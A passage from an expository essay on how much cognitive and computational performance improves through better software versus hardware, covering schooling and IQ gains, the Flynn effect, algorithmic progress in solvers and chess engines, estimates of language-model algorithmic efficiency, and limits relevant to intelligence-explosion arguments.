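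The 5.2 figure is the least convincing of these as a measure of lasting ability. Nearly half of the tests behind it covered subjects that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, and the gain on the others was only 3.8. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found no study of this type that followed the children into adulthood. The legal changes give better evidence of cause and effect, but only for people who would otherwise have left school early. The 1.2 figure may partly reflect differences in ability that the childhood tests missed. About 2 points a year is a reasonable middle estimate. For comparison, the correlation between brain volume and IQ predicts a gain of that size from a brain about 6% larger than average.

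Schooling does not seem to enlarge the brain. In 1972, Britain raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for everyone born from September 1957 onwards. Judd, Kievit and Lerch (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, compared brain scans of people born just before and just after that date. They found no difference in total volume, in the area or thickness of the cortex, or in any of the smaller regions they checked. But the scans were done about 46 years later, so an early difference could have faded, and the law had kept only about 10% of this fairly well-educated sample in school longer. The scans also can't show individual synapses, where most of what people learn at school is presumably stored. The result fits the idea that education changes software on nearly fixed hardware, but it doesn't prove it.

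The gains from school are broader than those from brain training. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that schooling raised the scores of 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 on working memory and unfamiliar reasoning problems as well as on tests of knowledge. This may be because school teaches far more. Ten sessions of brain training take about 12 hours, while a school year takes about a thousand hours and covers dozens of skills. A pupil who learned many narrow skills would do better on a wide range of tests even if none of the skills transferred far. Most of the studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob collected measured particular abilities, so they cannot show whether schooling also improves whatever general ability the tests have in common.

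### The Flynn effect

Whole populations have also improved at IQ tests. Publishers periodically adjust the scoring to keep the average at 100, and people who take both an old and a new version usually score higher on the old one. In 1984, the political scientist James Flynn used such comparisons to show that Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Researchers later found this rise, called the Flynn effect, in many other countries. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of 2.8 points a decade. At that rate, an average person from a century ago would score about 72 on today's tests.

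Genes could not have changed enough in that time to explain such a rise. But few people believe that the average adult of the 1920s was close to intellectually disabled, as a score of 72 would suggest today. Flynn argued that people had learned from modern life to think in the abstract categories that earn points on the tests. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a child today would probably say that both are mammals, while a child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The second answer is sensible but earns fewer points. Scores on abstract puzzles have in fact risen about twice as fast as scores on vocabulary and general knowledge.

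Other proposed causes include longer schooling, smaller families and greater familiarity with tests, which would all count as software. Five more years of school at 2 points each would account for 10 of the 28 points gained in a century, if the gains from successive years add up, which nobody has established. Better childhood nutrition, less disease and less lead in the environment would count as hardware. People grew taller over the same period, so their brains may have developed better too. Researchers have not agreed on how much each cause contributed, so the Flynn effect is a weaker test of software than the digit-span experiment, in which one adult used the same brain throughout.

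The gains have stopped or reversed in several countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose for men born between 1962 and 1975 and fell for those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between older and younger brothers, so the main cause can't be a change in which families were having children. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) found that adults' scores on several kinds of online reasoning test fell between 2006 and 2018, while scores on mentally rotating objects rose. This mix is easier to explain by changes in what people practise than by a general decline in their brains.

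### Better content, same learner

IQ points can't be compared directly with the elevenfold gain in digit span, because an IQ score shows where someone ranks among other people. Gaining 2 points does not mean thinking 2% better. Still, it is fairly clear that people can make very large gains on a narrow task when they start with a poor method, while gains across many tasks are smaller and take years of teaching.

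Almost all of these gains are in learned content. Faloon acquired a store of codes and a plan for retrieving them, but his learning algorithm presumably did not change. If practice had improved that algorithm or his short-term memory, he would probably have got better at remembering letters too.

Brain training may have failed because practice can't change the human learning algorithm. That explanation is at least as likely as the algorithm having little room for improvement, so a better algorithm might exist that no exercise could produce. Measuring how much a better algorithm would help would require changing the algorithm and running both versions on the same hardware, which nobody knows how to do with a person.

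## How much have better algorithms gained in ordinary computing?

With computer programs, researchers can measure software and hardware gains separately. They measure the software gain by running an old program and a new one on the same machine, and the hardware gain by running the same program on an old machine and a new one.

### Sorting a million names

One way to put n names in alphabetical order is to go through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. This takes about n² steps. A faster method, merge sort, splits the list in half repeatedly until each piece holds one name, then merges the pieces in order. Each round of merging handles every name once and doubles the size of the pieces, so a million names need about 20 rounds. In general, merge sort takes about n × log₂ n steps.

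| Names (n) | n² steps | n log₂ n steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million times |

At a billion steps a second, sorting a million names takes about 17 minutes by swapping and a fiftieth of a second by merge sort. A computer a thousand times faster would cut the 17 minutes to one second, but merge sort on the slower computer would still be 50 times faster than that. With only a thousand names, the faster computer would help more than switching to merge sort.

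### Uneven progress

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, counted steps in this way for 113 kinds of problem that textbooks treat as important. Algorithms had improved little or not at all for just under half of them. Another 14% saw enormous gains, typically because a new method made an impractical calculation practical.

They also compared these gains with the improvement in chips between 1978 and 2017. For problems with a thousand items, algorithms had improved faster than hardware in 18% of cases. The share rose to 30% for a million items and 43% for a billion. Algorithms for the median problem improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at these three sizes, less than hardware did.

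Algorithms for a given problem tend to improve in a few large jumps. In 1977, finding the stretch with the largest total in a list of n numbers took about n³ steps. By 1982 it took about n steps, a trillionfold gain for a list of a million numbers. There has been no comparable gain since, because a program has to read every number at least once.

Counting steps can exaggerate progress if each step of the new method takes much more work. Some fast methods for multiplying matrices are impractical for this reason. Sherry and Thompson could check for this problem in about two thirds of their cases, and it was rare among those. Their study covers only methods that guarantee an exact answer, so it leaves out the many programs designed to find a good answer rather than an exact one.

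### Planning problems

A bakery deciding how much bread and cake to make from limited flour and oven time has a linear optimisation problem. If some answers must be whole numbers, such as how many vans to buy, it has a mixed-integer problem, which is usually much harder. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared commercial solvers, the programs that handle such problems, from the start and end of that period.

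To measure the software gain, they ran old and new solvers on the same modern computer and compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each problem. To measure the hardware gain, they ran unchanged code on that computer and on an old Pentium III. Hardware had become about 20 times faster. Software had become about 9 times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones, for total speedups of about 180 and 1,000 times. These figures don't perfectly separate software gains from hardware gains, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores at once and most of the old ones could use only one.

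Mixed-integer solvers divide a problem into cases, such as buying at most two vans or at least three. They discard a group of cases once they can prove that it can't beat the best answer found so far. Most of the new methods rule out cases sooner. On one test problem, the old solver examined 687,056 cases and the new one only 915. Running the new solver on the faster computer cut the time from 411 seconds to 0.03.

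The factor of 50 comes from the 105 mixed-integer problems, out of 339, that both generations could solve within a day. It therefore leaves out what may be the most important gain, the ability to solve problems that the old solvers could not. A standard collection of 240 problems included 149 that no old solver could finish in a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically took less than two minutes. Faster hardware would probably not have helped the old solvers much, because they usually either solved a problem within two hours or failed to solve it within a day.

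The speed-up has no correct value for a problem that the old solver never finishes. Koch and colleagues showed that they could have reported a gain of 37, 335 or 8,125 times on the same collection of problems by changing the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems.

*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a software gain of 780,000 times for mixed-integer solvers between 1991 and 2015, or about 76% a year, compared with 22% in Koch and colleagues' study. Progress may have been faster in the 1990s, but the results also depend on the test problems, and the people who choose them may have an interest in the outcome. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the head of a commercial solver company designed and analysed one benchmark that showed rapid progress on linear problems over 21 years.

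### New solvers on old computers

A SAT problem asks whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a list of logical conditions, such as the rules for a timetable in which no teacher is in two rooms at once. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. Each side had three solvers and 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number of problems each side's solvers finished, both in this contest and on a computer of their own era.

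| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new software on the old computer did slightly better than the old software on the new computer. But when Fichte and colleagues counted the problems that at least one of each side's three solvers had finished, the sides tied at 124.

Software and hardware also helped more together than separately. Compared with running the old solvers on the old computer, changing only the software added 41 solved problems and changing only the hardware added 27, but changing both added 138. Part of the reason may be that programmers write for the computers they have. The solver that did best on the 2019 computer solved 195 problems there but only 77 on the 1999 computer, the fewest of the three new solvers.

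Early solvers guessed values and went back when they reached a contradiction. Later ones also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and record a rule against repeating them. This change accounts for much of the progress in software. Fichte and colleagues tested both methods using versions written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, to reduce the effect of differences in programming skill. On the 2019 computer, the early method solved 4 problems and the later one solved 98. When another program simplified each problem beforehand, the totals rose to 45 and 104, so a much simpler improvement could have closed part of the gap.

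### Chess programs

Elo ratings measure strength at chess. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points against them. To test how well Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, would have played on older computers, a researcher who posts online as Hippke limited how many positions it could examine.

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* estimated that the chess program Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1994. A more careful version, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, moved the date to 1997, the year IBM needed Deep Blue's 480 special chess chips to beat him. Home computers running the programs of their own time did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software would have saved roughly nine years of waiting for better hardware.

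The same experiment shows that extra compute helps a chess program less as the program gets stronger. Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3302 when it examined 17.5 million positions per move. Cutting that number by a factor of 16 lowered its rating by only 97 points. A second 16-fold cut lowered it by another 403 points, and a third by another 899.

Measuring the gain by running old chess programs on new computers is harder, because the old programs may lose every game. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke reports that Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost 1,000 games out of 1,000 to Stockfish. This showed that Rebel 6 was worse, but not by how much. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, processors at a similar price had become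 only about eight times faster for chess. The games were very fast, and the ratio could be different in longer ones.

Silver (2014) reports in *Komodo 8* that a new chess program running on a smartphone beat a leading program from 2006 running on a desktop computer about 50 times faster than the phone, with four wins and two draws. Six games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and the website that published the result also sold the winning program.

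In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had asked for tests like Hippke's, distinguishes two ways to measure the gain from better software. One measures how little compute the new program needs to match the old one, and the other measures how much compute the old program needs to match the new one. The second method usually shows a larger gain, because it includes the benefit of designing the new program for bigger computers. Christiano considers the first more useful for predicting what a large increase in research would achieve, since it comes closer to measuring what better ideas are worth without better machines.

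### Which problems people choose

Katja Grace looked for a broader pattern in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), partly to inform Yudkowsky's question about an intelligence explosion. She examined Boolean satisfiability (SAT), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. Gains from software were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

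The evidence behind that range varies in quality. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for around half of this. The factoring record grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but people also spent far more computing time on each new record, so Grace couldn't tell how much of the growth came from better methods. The physics examples came from a report that argued for more support for large simulations, so its authors had a reason to choose cases with rapid progress.

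Measured gains in SAT solving can depend heavily on how the problems are chosen. In regular competitions, where the organisers chose problems without knowing how well the next solvers would do, Grace found gains of 5% to 15% a year. But an expert who later picked examples to show solvers' progress listed one problem that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times. Both figures could be accurate, but the competitions are a better guide to what a typical user gained.

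Sherry and Thompson's survey protects best against this bias, because they took their problems from textbooks instead of looking for success stories. Even so, textbook authors may prefer problems with interesting solutions.

### Faster computers help people find better algorithms

Running two programs on the same computer shows how much better the new one is, but not whether anyone could have written it without faster computers. Chess programmers, for example, test each small change by having the new version play the old one. A change worth 5 Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to 50.7%, so telling the improvement from luck takes roughly ten thousand games. At a minute a game, that is about a week on one processor core and less than an hour on 200. A programmer with 200 cores can therefore try many more ideas in a year.

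Some ideas also need powerful hardware before they work. A commenter on Christiano's post cites KataGo, a neural network program for Go. It can run on a single processor core, hardly look ahead, and still play better than older programs could on large clusters. But training such a network takes far more compute than early Go programmers had. If we count only the compute used during a game, we credit software with a gain that depended heavily on hardware.

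Programmers also change their methods to suit new machines. In 2020, none of the leading solvers in Koch and colleagues' study used graphics chips, which are poorly suited to the calculations solvers usually do. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), better use of these chips is now making linear solvers faster.

This dependence makes it hard to give hardware or software a fixed share of the credit. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in a group of fields, including weather prediction and computer chess, to computing power, but some of that share may belong to algorithms that faster computers helped people find. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r from Stockfish's development at about 0.83. It also notes that hardware and software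 have improved at similarly rapid rates, and suggests that faster machines let researchers explore more complicated ideas. If so, past software gains probably overstate what the same researchers would have achieved with a fixed stock of chips.

### From narrow tasks to general intelligence

A computer can check whether a list is in order or who won a game of chess. Progress on such tasks is easy to measure, and also easier to achieve, because programmers can quickly see whether a change helped. Grace warns that skills with clear measures may improve faster than the vaguer ones people often care about more, such as choosing a good research question, which a program can't quickly score.

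Many of the gains also came from tricks that work on only one kind of problem. Another commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess programs improved through narrow tricks, such as tables of endgames, and that chess is unusual because its progress was so steady. Christiano replied to a similar objection that if extra research produces gains at a similar rate in several unrelated fields, it will probably do so in AI too. That is reasonable as weak evidence, but Sherry and Thompson's results show how much the rate can differ between problems.

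This unevenness matters more for a general mind than for a specialised program, because most jobs involve many kinds of thinking. If a project has two parts that take 50 hours each, and a new algorithm does one of them a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 50 hours.

The size of a gain also depends on how bad the old method was. Swapping neighbours is a poor way to sort a long list, so merge sort had a lot to improve on. Experts had already worked on the solvers of 2001 for decades, yet later solvers were still about 50 times faster on the mixed-integer problems that both could solve. So a mature program can be far from the best its hardware can run. But nobody knows whether the brain's learning algorithm has a lot of room for improvement, as the solvers of 2001 did, or only a little, like merge sort.

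## How much of the progress in language models comes from better software?

Language models can do a far wider range of tasks than chess programs or planning solvers, so their history is more relevant to the question of how much a general mind could improve through better software. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a piece of text. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of text in the first stage of training, called pretraining. Later stages train it for tasks such as answering questions and writing programs.

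Researchers usually judge pretraining by the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln p. A model that gives the right token 10% has a loss of about 2.3, and one that gives it 20% has a loss of about 1.6. No model could get the loss to zero, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next.

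As with chess programs, researchers can measure a software gain by dividing the compute an older method would need to reach a given loss by the compute the newer method used. But because large training runs are so expensive, hardly anyone repeats one with outdated software, and most estimates rely on statistics or small models instead.

### The eight-month estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced what became the standard estimate. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked for the rate of software progress that best fitted them. They started from a formula that relates the loss, L, to the number of weights in the network, N, and the number of tokens it learned from, D:

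L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model could avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the network and the text get bigger. Ho and colleagues assumed that better software has the same effect each year as increasing N and D. In their best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

At roughly that rate, software would have become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so larger machines contributed more than better software. Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000 figure literally, because they found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

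The method also assumes that all labs have equally good software at any date. Anson Ho, who led the work, later wrote for Epoch AI that this is clearly false, and that by one argument the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. The method further assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. The larger models in the data also tend to be newer, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better software from those of size.

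### Removing innovations one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested individual innovations instead. It started with a small, modern version of the transformer, the type of network introduced in 2017 that nearly all current language models use. It then replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

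Most of the changes made little difference. A newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, a better method for adjusting the weights during training gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a change in how the network keeps its internal signals at a steady size gave a 1.87-fold gain. Different schedules for shrinking the training steps differed by less than 5%.

The innovations' combined gain was also smaller than their individual gains would predict. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching from pre-2017 networks to transformers, gives 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. The paper's analogy is putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because the old engine doesn't suit the other parts, so the test would exaggerate the new engine's contribution.

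The experiments left out some innovations that are hard to test in small models. Published estimates put the gain at about 3 times from better data, 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 times from mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each token. Including these brings the total gain to about 76 times, still 290 times less than 22,000.

### Gains that grow with scale

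Scale-dependent improvements, which help large models more than small ones, are the most likely explanation for much of the gap. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at small scale and 4 at large scale. In 2018, a lab with a small computer adopts it and needs 100 units of compute instead of 110. Over the next five years, the lab invents nothing but buys more chips and increases its training run to a million units, where the old method would need four million for the same result.

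The lab had one good idea, and the gain from it rose from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 4 as the lab's computer grew. Someone who compared each year's model with the old method would see the gain growing by about 29% a year, and might wrongly conclude that the lab had a steady flow of good ideas. If the lab had kept the small computer, the gain would have stayed at 10%. A lab that tested the method only at small scale might even have rejected it, since random differences between training runs can hide a 10% gain.

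By contrast, a scale-independent improvement gives the same proportional gain at every size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, a way of steadying the signals inside a network. It sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common in today's models.

To look for scale dependence, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading type of language network before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The researchers trained both types at many sizes, up to about 20 million weights for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. In both, the avoidable part of the loss fell steadily as compute C increased:

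L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so cutting the avoidable loss by 10% takes about 3.1 times as much compute with a transformer and 4.8 times as much with an LSTM. Each further 10% cut therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage in compute efficiency by about 1.55. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. If the same trend continued to the training runs of 2023, an early transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

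Removing four post-2017 improvements from the transformer only lowered its exponent from 0.093 to 0.089. Together, those improvements gave only a 1.33-fold gain in small models, and probably not much more in large ones.

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistaken rule for using extra compute. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of it to train a larger network. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers should increase network size and training text in about equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. With 100 times as much compute, the 2020 rule gives a network 29 times larger and 3.5 times as much text, while Chinchilla scaling increases both about tenfold. The two rules give similar results in fairly small models, but by 2023 the correction gave a gain of about 3.7 times.

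Multiplying 352 by 3.7, and then by 2.6 for everything else, gives a total gain of about 3,360 times, or 11.7 doublings. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 10.4 of those doublings, or 88%.

### How firm is the total?

The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a total of 6,930 times, about double the figure in the paper's latest version. The scale-dependent share is close to 90% in both versions.

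The total is unstable because it depends on a long extrapolation, from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to the training runs of 2023, which used about 10²². Changing the difference between the two scaling exponents by up to a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Engineers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that transformers gain more from extra compute is much more secure than any particular total.

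The estimate of the scale-dependent share could also be too low, because the paper counts mixture-of-experts networks as a constant twofold gain. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* and found that the advantage grows with compute. They predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, then tested a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion weights for each token. It slightly outperformed an ordinary model with 6.1 billion weights trained on the same trillion tokens, while using less than a seventh of the compute.

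A critic objected in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* that the team led by Hans Gundlach had tested six innovations, while the field had produced more than 40. One omission, a newer method for adjusting weights called Muon, may give a twofold gain by itself. A member of the team replied that the study covers only 2012 to 2023, the period of the estimate they were trying to explain, and that Muon and several other important innovations came later. The study therefore can't show whether design has improved faster since 2023.

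The choice of baseline can even determine whether there seems to be any progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, all with the same design. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, where the gain is fixed at a factor of 2.

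### Better data or better models?

Loss is a poor way to judge training data. A model trained on textbooks may predict random web pages worse than one trained on web pages, yet answer science questions better. Researchers therefore usually have to compare training data by benchmark scores.

In September 2026, an experiment with small models separated progress in training recipes from progress in training text. The experimenters took one public recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from a much larger part of the web, and an AI classifier chose the pages most likely to improve performance. They judged the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

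With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, better text increased compute efficiency 12 times and better training recipes increased it 3.7 times. Measured in doublings, the better text accounted for about two thirds of the gain. The combined improvement was about 57% a year, or 15 times over the six years, well short of the 44 times found by multiplying the separate gains.

This is consistent with the finding that the transformer was so important. The 2019 recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the experiment began after the largest change in design. It also used small models, which would miss most of any gain that grows with scale, and tests that favour training on well-chosen educational text. Much of the research on models since 2019 has aimed to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which makes more compute usable but doesn't save any in a small model.

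Epoch AI doubts that model design alone explains recent progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold improvement in software each year would have made the later model about a million times as efficient. But both are transformers, and the differences between them don't seem large enough to explain such a gain. Epoch AI credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best case that better data explains much of the rest. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully processed text, much of it written by other models to teach particular skills, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

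Another comparison shows how hard it is to separate the effects of data and design after models have been trained. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched the scores of two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense, though it used only about a tenth of their compute. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* presents this as a gain that the known algorithms don't explain. But Gopher's training data also contained about 20 times as much text from books as theirs, so its advantage may have come from the books, undisclosed methods or both.

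Some gains from better data shrink as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested five ways of removing low-quality pages from a 670-million-token sample of a web archive. Their smallest model generally learned more from the filtered text. Models with at least 330 million weights eventually did better with the whole sample, after reading it many times. Large models even benefited from extra pages whose words were in random order. For an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that using every page could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is at least a thousand times more than today's largest training runs use, so filtering could remain useful for years.

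Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. If researchers count distillation as a software gain, they credit better methods with savings that depended on that compute.

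The earlier version of the Gundlach team's study attributed a factor of 6,930, out of the total 22,000, to changes other than data. Some readers took the remaining factor of about 3 as the most that data could have contributed. Fogelson, a co-author, replied that the paper makes no such claim about the remainder and isn't meant to explain improvements in capability more broadly. Both numbers come from the loss, so neither would show much of the benefit that better data brings on tests and practical tasks.

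### Reasoning and the cost of running a model

Since 2024, many of the largest improvements have come from training done after pretraining. Developers use a form of reinforcement learning in which they give a model problems with checkable answers and reward it for getting them right. The resulting model, called a reasoning model, learns to work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the gain from reasoning as the amount of extra pretraining the earlier model GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a set of difficult science questions, the estimate was about 9 times as much pretraining. Other comparisons gave results between 1 and 100 times, centred on about 10.

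In the one case where Epoch AI could separate the causes, about half of the gain came from the extra training and half from letting the model think longer. If the halves are measured in doublings, a tenfold gain splits into two gains of about threefold each. Only the training half is a gain in software alone, since the longer thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Reasoning models were much better at competition mathematics but hardly better at fiction or at guessing where someone took a photograph.

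The gain from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding successes, which are plentiful when a model solves one problem in ten but almost absent when it solves one in a million. For this reason, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that reasoning training likely helps larger models more. Nobody has measured this effect as cleanly as the gain from transformers.

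Better software also makes models cheaper to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. Some of that came from cheaper chips and some from companies cutting their profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, whose sellers have little room to charge more than the computing costs. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed a roughly threefold fall per year to software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the same estimate at 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

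*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes most of this fall to distillation. As the best models improve, developers use them to train better small ones, which then reach scores that once required a large model. If so, prices would fall more slowly without the training of larger models. Meanwhile, according to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the best models on the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, and about half of the progress on the difficult science questions came with higher spending.

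### Why the estimates differ so much

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho put overall software progress at about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This covers all stages of training, including the later ones that his 2024 estimate left out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that reach each level of capability with the least training compute so far.

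| Estimate | What needs less compute | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small-model experiment of 2026 | Pretraining to a given test score | 1.6 times |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining to a given loss, as training runs grew | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining to a given loss | 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model at a given test score | 3 times |
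| Epoch AI | All training to a given capability | 10 times |
| MIRI | Training the cheapest model at a given capability | 60 times |

The highest estimates deserve the most caution. Analysts often have to draw a trend through only a handful of models, and Ho notes that one such trend implies a gain of 30,000 times a year. Companies also tune their models to popular tests, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. Ho finds it more convincing to compare GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. They used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge. From this, Ho estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

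Ho accepts that scale dependence explains part of the measured progress but doubts that it explains nearly all of it. In the year before the review, models improved a great deal although training compute grew little. Better data seems to explain this more naturally than old innovations becoming more valuable in larger training runs.

### What a machine of fixed size would have gained

Figures that hold compute fixed are the most useful for judging how much better software helps on the same hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that, with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have produced a gain of about 20 times in a decade, less than the 32 times that hardware would gain if it doubled every two years. The gain was larger at 10¹⁸ FLOP, where Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of the paper to calculate a gain of 155 times between 2017 and 2025, compared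 with 21,400 times when the actual growth in training runs is included. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

Design progress since the transformer looks much slower. In the small-model experiment, recipes improved by about 24% a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar figure, about 30% a year, for changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Chinchilla correction.

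The same analysis compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small modern model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. A plausible breakdown is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from using the chips more efficiently. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they match the experiment's finding that data contributed more than design.

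Since 2019, small models have probably gained more from better training text than from better design. Their designs have improved at about the same rate as the mixed-integer solvers that Koch and colleagues tested, which gained 22% a year. The transformer was a much larger design advance, but most of its measured advantage over older networks appeared only as labs built larger machines.

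## How far could software improve before it reaches a limit?

Past rates of software progress don't show how much further software could improve. There must be a limit, because no program could make a pocket calculator do the work of a leading scientist. People have tried to find it by working out mathematically the fewest steps needed to solve a problem, and by comparing AI with the brain, which learns from far less data.

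### Is designing a mind like playing chess?

Computer chess gives one reason to doubt I. J. Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. From the 1980s to the 2010s, the ratings of the best chess programs rose in nearly a straight line, although computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially more intelligent designers would produce only linear improvement.

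In symbols, suppose that a machine's intelligence, I, improves at a rate proportional to its logarithm:

dI/dt = k × log I

Intelligence then grows roughly as T × log T over a time T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Multiplying the time by ten would make the machine only about 14 times as intelligent, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

Chess ratings, however, are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 50 points a year improves its odds tenfold every eight years. Its progress is linear in ratings but exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how much faster a better AI designer would find the next improvement, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion. The chess comparison therefore shows that Good was too confident, but it doesn't establish a limit on software improvement.

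### Hard problems and worst cases

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, might provide a firmer limit. Computer scientists treat a problem as easy if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such problems, which include sorting names, form a class called P. In the class NP, which includes P, a proposed answer is easy to check but a correct one may be hard to find. A head teacher can quickly check that a timetable never puts anyone in two rooms at once, but might have to try a huge number of timetables to find one that works.

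A problem is NP-hard if an easy method for solving it would give an easy method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows whether such methods exist, which is the P versus NP question. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson informally describes it as the question of whether trying the possibilities one by one is ever essentially the best method.

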